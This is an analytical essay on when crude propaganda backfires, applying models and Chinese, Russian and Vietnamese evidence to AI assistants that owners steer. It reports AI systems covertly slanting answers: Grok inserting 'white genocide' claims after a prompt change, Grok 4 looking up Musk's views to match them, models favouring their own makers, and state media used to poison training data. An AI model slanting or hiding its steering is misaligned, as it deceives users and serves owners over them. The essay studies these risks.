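# When Crude Propaganda Backfires, and What That Predicts for AI Assistants Steered by Their Owners

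## What counts as crude propaganda, and what an owner-steered assistant is

Propaganda is communication that a government or another interested party puts out to move opinion its way. Scholars have disagreed for a century about how well it works. According to *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), early writers such as Walter Lippmann saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders, while survey researchers in the 1940s and 1950s found that months of campaigning switched very few votes. AI assistants, or chatbots, are a newer channel for the same kind of influence. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, many of whom ask about politics, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). The company that runs an assistant can tilt its answers, as can an owner with strong opinions or a government with power over the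 company.

One obvious tilt appeared in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Users noticed almost at once, as Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) reported. A quieter tilt would have left unrelated answers unchanged and only chosen facts a little differently when somebody asked about South Africa. Research on state propaganda bears on whether that would have worked better, but the terms need to be defined first because people tend to use "crude", "obvious" and "ineffective" interchangeably.

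### Hard and soft propaganda

*The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Huang, 2018) defines government propaganda by its features, as inaccurate, exaggerated or made-up information or rhetoric that favours a regime or disparages its opponents. Older definitions relied on its purpose, such as transmitting political values. Hard propaganda is the crude, heavy-handed or preposterous kind. Huang's Chinese examples include posters with wooden slogans, overly sentimental patriotic films and newspapers in impenetrable official prose. Soft propaganda is subtler, and reaches people through credible-looking news, drama, entertainment or the framing of a story.

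Huang admits that nobody can draw a precise line between the two, because it depends on the context and the audience, but says that people in a given political setting can generally recognise some messages as crude. That seems right, but it leaves room for circular reasoning. If a researcher calls a message crude because the audience saw through it, then "crude propaganda fails" is true by definition. The claim can be tested only if somebody judges the crudeness from the message itself, by how extravagant or implausible it is, before looking at its effect.

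Soft influence also fits the first half of the definition poorly. A news bulletin can consist entirely of true items that all flatter the president. A better word for this is slant, which means a consistent tilt in what a source selects, stresses or leaves out, with or without false statements. OpenAI's published rules for its models, quoted in *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026), forbid steering users toward an agenda and count "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a form of such steering.

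### Crude, visible and intrusive are different things

Crudeness is a property of a message's content, and is separate from whether the persuasion is overt or covert. Persuasion is overt when the audience can see its purpose and covert (some researchers say "stealth") when that purpose is hidden. Talgatova's (2026) review, *Information Control in Autocracies*, likewise treats overt versus covert as an attribute that can vary within any type of control. Research on AI often makes concealment part of the definition of manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective the user does not know about, and does not specify whether the steering is skilful.

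A message can be open without being crude, like a newspaper editorial that names its candidate and argues the case from evidence. Another example comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). At the end of the field experiment, a chatbot argued at length against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. Those participants recognized the attempt, rating the chatbot far more likely to be trying to persuade them than did people who had chatted with it about autumn.

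Grok's baseball answers show the reverse, a hidden instruction with clumsy results. In a statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI said that an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Users could see only the output, and much of the prose was, oddly, not especially wooden. Axios reports that under a photograph of a grassy landscape, Grok attributed the claim of a racial motive to "some" people, noted that crime affects all races, and disowned exaggeration, while also urging distrust of mainstream denials. In a conversation about South African farms, a reader might have taken this for a cautious if slanted summary.

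It was given away by appearing in conversations about something else. That habit therefore deserves its own name, intrusion, to separate it from crudeness and from visible purpose. Because the episode involved intrusion, it is evidence of what happens when an assistant changes the subject, and much weaker evidence of what happens when it argues badly on a subject the user has raised.

### What a message can do to its audience

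A message persuades when it moves people toward the position it argues for. Often it has no measurable effect. One reason is discounting, in which people give less weight to a source they think is slanted, so the message's effect shrinks toward zero but doesn't reverse. Backfire is a stronger claim, that the message moves people away from its position. According to Huang, an unpersuasive message backfires by provoking its audience into arguing back, and a preposterous one also reminds them of what they dislike about the regime. A propagandist loses only some money if the audience discounts a message, but would have done better to say nothing if it backfires.

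Propaganda can also deter people from protesting without persuading them. Huang observes that Chinese citizens frequently dislike and ridicule Xinwen Lianbo, the state's main television news programme, yet the government displays its resources by being able to put it in front of the whole country at seven every evening. A viewer can come away with a lower opinion of the government and less inclined to protest, and Huang's survey experiment in China found both effects. A researcher who asks only about opinions will therefore miss the deterrent effect. A company that runs a chatbot has no police force, so deterrence presumably carries over to AI only where a state backs the assistant.

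### How researchers measure the effect

Experiments on attitudes usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare results from a five-point scale with results from a hundred-point scale. The open argument about basic income moved participants by 0.36 SD, which Velez and colleagues translate into 0.49 points on their five-point scale, so one SD was about 1.4 points. They also treated one survey item as a ballot proposal and counted neutral answers as votes against. Measured that way, the same conversation raised support by 21 percentage points. All three figures describe the same effect, but the last sounds much larger because a shift of half a point can move many people from "neutral" to "support".

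Studies of voting and of mass media more often use the persuasion rate: of the people who received a message and did not already agree with it, the percentage whom it won over. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

$$f = 100 \times \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \times \frac{1}{1 - y_0}$$

where $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message asks, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares who received it, and $y_0$ is the share who would have done it anyway. Their example is a mailing that urges people to vote and raises turnout by one percentage point, which sounds feeble. But suppose the mailing reached only 10 percent of the treatment group, and 80 percent would have voted regardless. Out of 1,000 people, 100 got the letter, and 20 of those were not going to vote. One percentage point of 1,000 is ten extra voters, so the letter won over ten of the twenty people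 it could have won over, a persuasion rate of 50 percent.

The one-point gain in that example is the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including people it never reached. A government or company would use it to judge a whole campaign. The persuasion rate is closer to a measure of how strongly the message affects people who receive it. A powerful message can therefore have a small campaign effect, and much of the apparent disagreement about propaganda and AI comes from comparing one kind of number with the other.

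The persuasion rate is awkward for studying backfire because its usual interpretation assumes that the message drives nobody away, as Jun and Lee (2024) make explicit in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*. Suppose 100 people hear a broadcast, and half of them already support the government. The broadcast wins over ten opponents and repels ten supporters. Average support has not moved, so the formula gives a rate of zero, even though the broadcast persuaded 20 percent of the opponents and a fifth of the audience changed sides. Jun and Lee show that in such cases the standard calculation still gives a lower bound on the share persuaded, but it does not measure how many people the message put off. The commonly used version of the formula can also err upward, and often overstates the true rate, according to *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. An average near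 zero, in any unit, may conceal two groups moving in opposite directions, and researchers have to look at the groups separately to find out.

### Where an owner can steer an assistant

An owner-steered assistant gives answers that a company, its owner or a state has deliberately tilted toward its own views. They can do this in roughly four places.

The earliest point at which an assistant can be steered is its training data. A language model starts by learning to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, and it picks up opinions along with grammar and facts. Whoever chooses the text therefore has some influence over the opinions. In June 2025, The Decoder reported that Musk planned to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain it on the corrected version. A state can influence training data without owning the model, by filling the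 web with its own media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues gave an openly available model extra training on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 percent of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers.

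Post-training then turns a text predictor into something that answers questions. Timoneda describes two steps. The company first shows the model questions paired with the answers it would like. Then people rank several answers to the same question from best to worst, and the company trains the model to produce the kind that ranks well. The raters work partly from written guidelines, and whoever writes those has to decide which political questions have a right answer and how to treat a user who holds a wrong one. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports 1.7 to 2.7 times as much politically aligned content in pre-training data as in post-training data. But companies choose post-training material for its effect on behaviour, and models generalise from it. As few as 1,000 example pairs can teach a model to follow instructions it has never seen, though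 the same may not hold for political leanings.

The system prompt is the easiest of the four to change, because it requires no retraining. It is a set of standing instructions that the company gives the model before each conversation, usually unseen by the user. In July 2025, new instructions had Grok assume that some media information was biased, and users soon complained of a tilt to the right, according to Fortune (2025). Companies can also add filters that block a question before it reaches the model or alter an answer before the user sees it. For most purposes these belong with the prompt, since both work without changing the model itself.

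Finally, many assistants search the web before they answer, and an owner can influence what they search. In *Grok*, a post on a software developer's blog, Willison (2025) asked the newly released Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and saw it look up Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Although this looks like obvious steering, xAI said that nobody had told the model to do it. In xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted four days later, the model was asked for its opinion and reasoned that it ought to match its company's.

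Outsiders can seldom check whether that explanation is complete. Developers disclose only part of what they do, so, as Timoneda notes, an observer usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour, let alone whether anyone intended it. Models tend to share the outlook of the places they come from, but a company's region affects its training text, choice of languages and moderation rules all at once, and *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* concedes that these influences are hard to separate. A slanted assistant is therefore not necessarily an owner-steered one. The clearest evidence of intent is a legal order. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes biases that a model inherits from its society from restrictions that the Chinese government requires companies to impose.

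### The simple prediction

Whether an AI assistant's steering persuades people is separate from whether they notice it. The people who argued with the chatbot about basic income recognised an attempt to persuade them and changed their minds anyway. An assistant could also avoid all suspicion by saying so little that it persuaded nobody. The lesson people usually draw from propaganda, that crude steering fails and gets caught while subtle steering works and goes unnoticed, is a plausible prediction for AI, but it treats persuasion and detection as a single outcome.

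Whether a tilt is detected also depends on who is looking for it. Finke and Casper prompted 21 models to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about AI companies, and found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI responded more favorably to stories about their own makers than to stories about other companies. A user in an ordinary conversation would have no way to see this difference. It took a large statistical comparison to reveal it, so an auditor may still be able to detect a tilt that every user misses.

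## Why audiences discount a slanted source, and when they turn against it

How much a slanted source persuades its audience depends partly on how much of the slant they already allow for. The usual way to calculate this is Bayes' rule, which gives how strongly a person should believe something after hearing news, based on how strongly she believed it before and how likely the news would be if the belief were true or if it were false.

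### A listener who allows for slant

Suppose a listener puts the probability that a new farm policy works at 0.4. A government outlet always praises a policy that works, and praises a failing one with probability $b$, so $b$ measures its slant. When she hears praise, her belief should become

$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{praise}) = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6b}$$

The numerator is the chance that the policy works and the outlet praises it. The denominator is the chance of hearing praise at all.

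| Slant $b$ | How often she hears praise | Belief after praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.57 |
| 2/3 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.40 |

Praise from an honest outlet leaves her with no doubt. At $b = 1$ the outlet praises everything, so she learns nothing from its praise and her belief stays at 0.4. In the rows in between, she partly discounts the praise.

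Her belief never falls below 0.4 in the table. The slant can't exceed 1, so the denominator can't either, and even the most suspicious listener only ignores the outlet. Discounting alone can therefore reduce the effect of propaganda to zero, but it can't make propaganda backfire. For that to happen in this setup, the outlet would have to be more likely to praise bad policies than good ones. If a government praised half of its good policies and nine-tenths of its bad ones, perhaps because it advertises whatever most needs defending, praise would lower her belief to 0.27. This is plausible. Huang notes that China's turn to cruder propaganda coincided with slowing economic growth, and an audience that had noticed such a pattern could reasonably take loud praise as a bad sign.

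All of this assumes that she knows $b$. Now suppose she expects a slant of 0.2 and the true figure is 0.6. She hears praise 76 percent of the time, and each time her belief rises to 0.77 when it should rise only to 0.53. When she hears no praise, she knows the policy has failed, so her belief averages 0.58 across the two cases. If she knew the true slant, her average belief would stay at 0.4 whatever the slant was, because she would give praise less weight the more often she expected to hear it. The outlet therefore raises her average belief only because it is more slanted than she expects, which gives it a reason to hide its slant. The gain may not last, since after twenty policies she will have heard praise about fifteen times when she expected to hear it about ten times.

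The same arithmetic works against an outlet with an undeserved bad reputation. If she expects 0.6 and the truth is 0.2, her average belief drops to 0.27, although no item of praise lowered it. A researcher who looked only at averages might mistake this for backfire.

### How much slant a known partisan can afford

A government can change what people do even when they know exactly how slanted its outlet is. Suppose a listener supports a policy if she thinks it at least as likely to work as to fail. Without the outlet, she puts the chance that it works at 0.4 and opposes it. With a slant of $b = 2/3$, praise raises her estimate to exactly 0.5, so she supports the policy. The outlet praises 80 percent of policies, and she supports all of those even though she knows that only 40 percent of policies work. With any more slant, praise would leave her estimate below 0.5 and she would support none.

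*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a slanted source can sway a rational audience that knows how it is slanted. In its main example, a judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and a prosecutor designs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge knows the design and still convicts 60 percent. Bayes' rule keeps her average belief in guilt at 30 percent, but she convicts whenever the investigation makes her at least 50 percent sure. The prosecutor gets the most convictions by making each finding of guilt just convincing enough to reach that threshold. She acquits only when she is certain of innocence, because the investigation never clears a guilty defendant. Similarly, if a government outlet praises every successful policy and some failed ones, a listener can be certain that a policy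 it doesn't praise has failed. A slanted source's admissions ought therefore to be the most believable things it publishes.

The prosecutor's trick works only because he commits to choosing the investigation in view of the judge and reporting the result honestly. A government, by contrast, can overrule the editor after seeing the harvest figures. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models a report that follows the announced rule with some probability and otherwise carries whatever message the leader wants, while the audience can't tell which has happened. In the farm example, if listeners think there is a 20 percent chance that the government has overruled the editors and ordered praise, praise works only if the editors keep their own slant to 0.58 or less. If listeners put the chance of interference above two-thirds, praise won't persuade them even if the editors are perfectly honest.

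Listeners can also switch off. Gehlbach and Sonin (2008), in *Government Control of the Media*, put this into a model in which citizens decide whether to do something the government wants, such as attending a state rally. It costs them 1 and returns $r$ if conditions are right and nothing otherwise. At $r = 2$ they act when they think the odds are better than even, so this is nearly the same listener as before. But watching the news also takes time, and a slant of two-thirds leaves a viewer who hears praise exactly indifferent about what to do. The news is then worthless to her, and she'll turn it off if she has anything better to do. A government that cares only about getting people to act does best with a slant of

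$$b^* = \max\left[0,\ \frac{\theta(r-2)}{2(1-\theta)}\right]$$

where $\theta$ is the prior belief that conditions are right. At $\theta = 0.4$ and $r = 2$ this is zero. The freedom to stop watching has cut the best slant from two-thirds to nothing! It isn't always so drastic. With $r = 2.4$, viewers have more to gain from the right decision and will put up with noisier news, so the best slant is 0.13, but a captive audience would still have acted on praise at anything up to 0.93.

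Advertising reduces slant further, because an outlet loses some revenue with every viewer who leaves. Gehlbach and Sonin find that private ownership usually restrains slant more than state ownership does, because a government has to compensate a private owner for lost advertising, and some of that money is wasted in the transfer. But a large advertising market can also make it worthwhile for the government to seize the outlet.

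Their result assumes that viewers can see the editorial line and that everybody prefers less slant to more. Gehlbach and Sonin find the first assumption especially plausible for broadcasting, where a change of presenter is hard to miss. Evidence from Russia, discussed below, suggests that the second is wrong for many people.

### Messages that count against their sender

So far the listener has learned only about the policy, but she can also learn about the sender. This is the simplest way for a message to actually backfire with a perfectly rational audience.

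Suppose she thinks a ruler equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Suppose also that 20 percent of competent rulers allow crude flattery of themselves in the press, and 60 percent of incompetent ones do. Then she reads a gushing poem about the ruler on the front page:

$$P(\text{competent} \mid \text{flattery}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.25$$

Her belief in the ruler's competence has halved. If the newspaper had printed no poem, her belief would have risen to 0.67. Nobody has measured these percentages, but only their ratio affects the drop. Incompetent rulers are three times as likely to produce the poem, so reading it divides the odds of competence by three.

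Huang makes a similar point, that preposterous messages remind people of what they dislike about the regime, but the calculation adds two conditions. First, crudeness matters only to the extent that bad rulers are more likely than good ones to produce it. A well-argued editorial in the ruler's favour, which either kind of ruler could commission, would not change her opinion of his competence, even with the government's name at the top. Second, the crudeness has to be news to her. If she already knew that this ruler's office produces such poems every week, she would learn nothing new from another one. Crude propaganda should therefore do the most damage when it comes as a surprise.

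She might also think less of the ruler without changing her mind about his farm policy. Researchers would miss her lower opinion of him if they asked only about the policy, and they could underestimate how persuasive the message was if they asked only about the ruler.

### Do people argue back?

Another explanation of backfire is psychological reactance. People who feel that someone is trying to limit their freedom to choose may resent it and reassert that freedom, sometimes by moving the opposite way. A related idea is persuasion knowledge, which people build up over a lifetime as they learn to recognise the tactics of advertisers and politicians, and which changes how they respond when they spot one. Recognising a tactic might only lead them to discount the message. The message backfires only if they resent the attempt to persuade them or search hard for counterarguments.

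This account and the previous one differ on which messages are likely to backfire. If backfire comes from resentment at being pushed, as the psychological account holds, an open attempt to persuade should provoke resistance even when it is done well, so the propagandist should avoid being seen to push. If backfire comes from what a message reveals about its sender, the same competent attempt should do no harm, and the propagandist should avoid crudeness instead.

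The idea of backfire dates back to at least 1944, when researchers studying an American election campaign reported "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they read or heard, according to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018). In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed students mixed evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime, and both supporters and opponents reported becoming more extreme in their views. In 2010, Nyhan and Reifler found that conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. By then, many scholars expected that challenging people's views would often harden them.

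Larger experiments have mostly failed to find this effect. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, deliberately choosing polarised subjects where backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections triggered it, though Guess and Coppock count one case among the project's 36 variations on the 2010 design. One suggested reason is that arguing with a correction takes mental effort, which most people tend to avoid, as Flynn and Li summarise the findings in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. In an interview with Poynter (2016), Wood and Porter did not entirely reject the theory of motivated reasoning. Their participants accepted facts more readily when the facts contradicted the other party, but people across the political spectrum generally moved at least part of the way towards the facts.

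In their experiments, Guess and Coppock tested for backfire separately among people who started out for and against a position, which matters because an overall average could hide backfire in one group. They ran the first experiment in June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, when feelings about guns were strong. A nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans saw graphs suggesting that gun control reduces gun deaths and assaults, graphs suggesting that it doesn't, or no information. The graphs came from an academic article that Guess and Coppock had invented. They found no backlash among either supporters or opponents of gun control.

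In their second experiment, on the minimum wage, arguments for raising it had a larger effect on opponents (0.86 scale points) than on people who already supported a rise (0.29), according to the corrected table in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. In the third, supporters of the death penalty who read evidence against it became about a third of a point less supportive. Opponents who read evidence in its favour barely moved, but they didn't become more opposed.

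Backlash may still happen. Nobody can observe how the same person would have answered both with and without a message, so a few people may move against the evidence even when their group, on average, moves with it. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their method can detect backlash but can't rule it out. They also cite experiments that did find it, including one in which correcting a false belief about vaccines made wary people less willing to vaccinate, a result the same researchers later replicated. They conclude that backlash is "the exception, not the rule".

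That is a serious problem for the second account as a general theory. If people usually argued against unwelcome messages, they should have done so about guns two weeks after a massacre. The chatbot that argued openly about basic income is also hard to reconcile with this account, because its listeners saw what it was doing and still moved toward its position. But these results are much weaker evidence against the first account. Graphs from a dry academic article give readers little reason to despise whoever sent them. The experiments also measured opinions on the issue, whereas the first account says that hard propaganda hurts people's opinion of the sender. Resentment might matter more when a message is insulting or inescapable, as state propaganda often is and a survey experiment usually isn't.

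### Propaganda as a show of strength

Crude propaganda may make people think less of a ruler, yet many rulers keep producing it. One possible explanation is that they aren't trying to persuade anybody.

The blog post *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015) discusses an essay in which the historian Paul Veyne uses Trajan's Column in Rome as his example. A frieze of 184 scenes and about a thousand figures winds up thirty metres of marble, and nobody on the ground can make out the carvings above the first two turns. The column was useless for telling Romans about the conquest of Dacia, but it worked very well as a display of what an emperor could afford to build, and the excess of unreadable carving was meant to add to that display.

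Huang's 2015 article, also called "Propaganda as Signaling", turns this into a theory of modern propaganda, which underlies his remarks on China's seven o'clock news. Suppose 80 percent of strong regimes can impose a message that the public finds ridiculous, but only 20 percent of weak ones can. A citizen who thought the regime equally likely to be strong or weak will, after seeing such a message, put the chance that it is strong at 0.8. The same message lowered her belief in the ruler's competence to 0.25, and both conclusions are rational. If she is deciding whether to join a protest, her belief in the regime's strength may matter more.

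Huang tested the theory on students at a Chinese university, who had to take courses in political education. Only 8 percent said they had studied even somewhat actively, and the rest listened casually, crammed before the exam or skipped classes. Huang compared students who remembered more of the material with those who remembered less, accounting for academic standing, family income and Communist Party membership. Those who remembered more were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

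This evidence is only suggestive, because Huang didn't randomly assign who would remember the lectures. The blog's author, who likes the signalling theory, wonders whether the better students were better at judging how strong the government was. Controlling for academic standing only partly addresses that worry. Huang's later survey experiment is a better test because it randomly assigned who saw the propaganda.

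Wedeen (2015), in *Ambiguities of Domination*, describes propaganda that demands more of its audience than a show of resources does. In Syria under Hafiz al-Asad, official rhetoric called the president, among other things, the country's "premier pharmacist". Most Syrians didn't believe such claims, and neither did many of the people who wrote them, but they had to act as if they did. This made people complicit and isolated them from one another, since nobody could easily tell who was pretending. Absurdity is useful here in a way it wasn't for Trajan, because solemnly repeating an absurd claim shows obedience, whereas someone who repeats a plausible one may just believe it.

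The economist Konstantin Sonin has a different explanation for lies that nobody believes, summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute. A citizen who catches her own leader in an obvious lie may conclude that politicians everywhere lie, including any who might replace him. Sonin's father saw a kitchen full of appliances at the 1959 American exhibition in Moscow. Visitors knew not to trust the Soviet government's rival display, and he, like many others, assumed that the American kitchen was fake too. In Sonin's model, the lie reduces the credibility of both the leader and his possible replacements, so he can still benefit overall. The same reasoning applies in democracies, where a candidate may lie blatantly to make an opponent seem equally dishonest.

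### Propaganda for people who already agree

Most of these theories assume a sceptical public that the regime has to persuade or frighten, but *Rethinking Propaganda* (Shirikov, 2022) argues that this assumption is often wrong. Vladimir Putin had broad support for most of his rule, and had more to gain from keeping it than from winning over critics. The result is what Shirikov calls affirmation propaganda, in which state media reassure supporters and earn their trust by repeating what they already believe. The regime can later draw on that trust when it has messages they would less readily accept.

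Shirikov's main evidence is an online quiz, which he advertised on Facebook in 2020 as a test of how well Russians could spot fake news. The working paper analyses about 267,000 judgments from 15,637 respondents. Putin's supporters were 11 percentage points more likely than his critics to believe stories that flattered Russia or attacked the West, and 18 points less likely to believe critical ones. Ordinary plausibility had little to do with it. Of two made-up reports, 73 percent of supporters believed that California had banned the words "husband" and "wife", but only 23 percent believed that Pope Francis had given Putin a once-in-a-century medal as an "Angel, Guardian of Peace". Both stories are preposterous, but the first fits what many supporters already thought about America, while the second only flatters Putin.

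Shirikov also randomly assigned each story a state or an independent outlet's logo. Supporters were 2 to 3 points more likely to believe a story with a state outlet's logo, a small effect compared with the differences that content made. *Preferring Propaganda* (Blum, 2023) reports a compatible result. In its "blind taste test", which hid the source, regular viewers of state news still preferred its content to that of independent outlets.

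In a separate survey, 58 percent of Putin's supporters said that Channel One, a main state television station, wasn't independent of the authorities, yet 89 percent of those who said so called its coverage mostly accurate. Almost 60 percent of supporters also knew of at least one independent outlet, and all of these outlets were easy to reach online at the time. These findings don't fit well with the simple model of discounting, in which someone who knows a source is slanted trusts it less.

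The model can account for it with one change, an idea that Shirikov takes from the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. People rarely find out whether a report was true, so they judge an outlet's accuracy by what they already believe. Suppose a supporter and a critic of a government policy both think an outlet is equally likely to be accurate or no better than a coin toss, and the outlet then praises the policy. If the supporter was 90 percent sure that the policy works, she now puts the chance that the outlet is accurate at 64 percent. If the critic was only 10 percent sure, he puts it at 17 percent. The same broadcast raises the supporter's trust in the outlet and lowers the critic's, even though both reason correctly.

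State media can therefore lose its credibility advantage among supporters by being fair. Strong supporters found critical stories with a state logo no more believable than the same stories from independent outlets. If they thought like Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, they should have found an admission by state media especially convincing. Shirikov describes this as backfire, although losing an advantage of two or three points is much milder than moving people the other way, and he concedes that the statistical evidence isn't definitive. Some respondents may also have doubted that Channel One would run such a story. Shirikov describes the same pattern in his later summary of the published study, *Propaganda That Sells*.

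What counts as "crude" therefore depends on the audience. A slogan that puts critics off may be what supporters tuned in for, and a subtler bulletin that wins a little respect from critics may disappoint supporters. Shirikov argues that when the two groups are far enough apart, no single broadcast can please both.

### What a company keeps when it cannot punish anyone

Much of this theory concerns states with police forces and captive audiences. A company that steers its own AI assistant has neither, so some parts of the theory apply to it better than others.

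The theory of power applies least well to AI assistants. When an owner makes a chatbot repeat his opinions, users learn that he controls it, which they already knew, and those who laugh aren't punished. Wedeen's mechanism depends on people acting as if they believe in front of one another, but most conversations with an assistant are private. The display might impress the company's own staff, who can lose their jobs, but they are a much smaller audience. An owner who can't deter users lacks the best reason a government has for being crude on purpose.

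Crude slant in an AI assistant should damage its owner's reputation just as crude propaganda damages a government's. A user who sees an assistant fawn over its owner can infer that the company is careless or doesn't mind misleading people, and may then trust the assistant less about medicine or tax as well. This hurts a company more than a dictatorship, because users can easily switch to a competitor. Sonin's argument suggests that a user won't have a reason to switch if she decides that every company must be doing the same thing less clumsily.

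Users can discount what a slanted assistant tells them too, but they have more trouble judging how slanted it is. Gehlbach and Sonin's viewers know the editorial line of a channel that everybody can watch. A user sees only her own conversations, the slant may affect only a few topics, and the company can change the system prompt overnight. Someone who formed her opinion of the assistant before such a change can be like the listener who expects 0.2 and gets 0.6. A company could publish its instructions and stick to them, which would give users the observable commitment that Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory requires, but users would still have to believe that the published instructions were the ones in use.

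Users' ability to leave an assistant protects them less than the television model implies. In that model, viewers leave a slanted channel because the slant makes its news useless to them, and news is all they came for. Most people open an assistant to fix a spreadsheet or draft a letter. A tilt in its answers about immigration doesn't make it worse at those tasks, so they may stay for years without forming a view of its politics.

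Affirmation probably transfers best to AI assistants, because it needs no coercion and gives users a reason to stay. An owner who shares his customers' views can gain their trust by having the assistant repeat those views. But by Shirikov's logic, the trust depends on telling users what they already believe, so an owner who wants to change their minds has to lose some of that trust. A broadcaster has to choose which audience to please because everyone hears the same bulletin, whereas an assistant can flatter a left-wing user in one conversation and a right-wing user in the next. A company that did this, though, would be following its users' opinions rather than spreading its owner's.

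## Experiments in which heavy-handed state messages cost support

The most direct evidence that crude propaganda backfires comes from a small survey experiment that Huang ran in China in April 2016. He recruited 598 people through a Chinese website that pays users for small tasks, sent them to an American survey site where they could answer anonymously, and randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups each saw a different piece of real propaganda from earlier that year, and the fourth saw none.

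One group read "General Secretary, the Sight of Your Back and the Look of My Eyes", a poem by an editor at the state news agency Xinhua about Xi Jinping's recent tour of three state media organisations. The poem came with a photograph from the tour showing the slogan "Central Television is surnamed Party; absolutely loyal; please inspect us." Another group read an editorial that used language reminiscent of the Cultural Revolution to attack Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had publicly challenged Xi's demand that the media be loyal to the Party. The last group read a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers were satisfied with state television's New Year gala. The government had packed the four-hour show with praise for the Party, and Chinese internet users had widely ridiculed it.

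Everyone then answered questions about the state of the country, the government's responsiveness, its anti-corruption campaign, its propaganda, and whether they would like to move abroad. Huang scored each answer from 0 to 1, reversed the score for moving abroad, and added the scores into an index that spans five points. He also asked whether people would join a protest against the government, using the code phrase "collective walk", which Chinese internet users understand. The table gives each group's difference from the control group, with standard errors in brackets. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

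| Message | Attitude index (range of 5) | Willingness to protest (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poem about Xi | −0.313 (0.094) | −0.067 (0.034) |
| Attack on Ren | −0.203 (0.093) | −0.084 (0.033) |
| Gala report | −0.053 (0.090) | −0.059 (0.034) |
| All three combined | −0.188 (0.077) | −0.069 (0.028) |

The poem's total effect on attitudes looks large because it is a sum across questions; the average is about 0.06 per question. The effect was spread fairly widely. Ratings of the country and of the government's responsiveness each fell by almost 0.09, and interest in moving abroad rose by 0.06. The attack on Ren, by contrast, barely changed the rating of the government's responsiveness (a drop of 0.016), and its largest effect was to increase interest in leaving the country. Perhaps readers found it more frightening than absurd.

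The gala report had no clear effect on attitudes, which Huang attributes to its bland language. This fits the calculation in the previous section, where a message hurts its sender only if bad rulers are more likely than good ones to produce it. Many governments, good and bad, exaggerate the popularity of a television show. But the three messages also differ in subject and format, so crudeness is only one of several things that might explain the order of their effects.

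### Thinking less of a government and protesting less

The same poem made people unhappier with their government and less willing to protest against it. The signalling theory predicts both effects, since a ruler can look stronger and less likeable at once. Huang applies the theory even to the gala report, reasoning that a state able to publish such an obvious exaggeration must have firm control of the press. He also considers a rival explanation, that the propaganda won over some readers and left the rest expecting fewer people to join a protest. He rejects it because no subgroup of his respondents became more favourable to the government.

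Evidence from Vietnam supports the idea that propaganda can work as a warning without persuading people. In *A Warning from Above*, Trinh and Truong (2025) surveyed 950 people about propaganda directed against protesters. The propaganda seemed to reduce support for protest mainly by changing people's beliefs about the government's readiness and ability to punish, and less by making the protesters look illegitimate.

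People who have just read an attack on a man punished for speaking out may also be more careful about what they admit in a survey. General caution wouldn't explain why the same people criticised the government more on the other questions, but they may have been cautious only about protest, since saying they would join one is riskier than giving the government a lukewarm rating. Whether their answers were sincere or cautious may hardly matter to the regime. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, argue that propaganda that only frightens people into hiding their views still helps keep a government in power.

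People also have to guess what everybody else will do. In July and August 2018, an experiment on these guesses included 895 Chinese internet users. Some saw one of four state messages, among them a slick video about the country's achievements and an article claiming that the whole world was reading Xi's book. They then answered questions about the government, first for themselves and then as they thought an average person who had seen the same material would.

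The messages raised people's own support for the regime by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and their estimate of other people's support by 9.2 points. Their own willingness to protest didn't change, but their estimate of other people's willingness fell by 5.6 points. People who expected fewer others to protest were less willing to protest themselves. Propaganda may therefore deter people from protesting even if they don't believe it, as long as they think their neighbours do.

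That last step relies on a statistical method that assumes nothing else influences both answers. Even if that assumption holds, the total effect on protest was zero. The articles about Xi's book and China's space station seem to have had another effect that made readers more willing to protest and cancelled out the deterrence. One guess is that praise for a great country reminded people of the local abuses holding it back.

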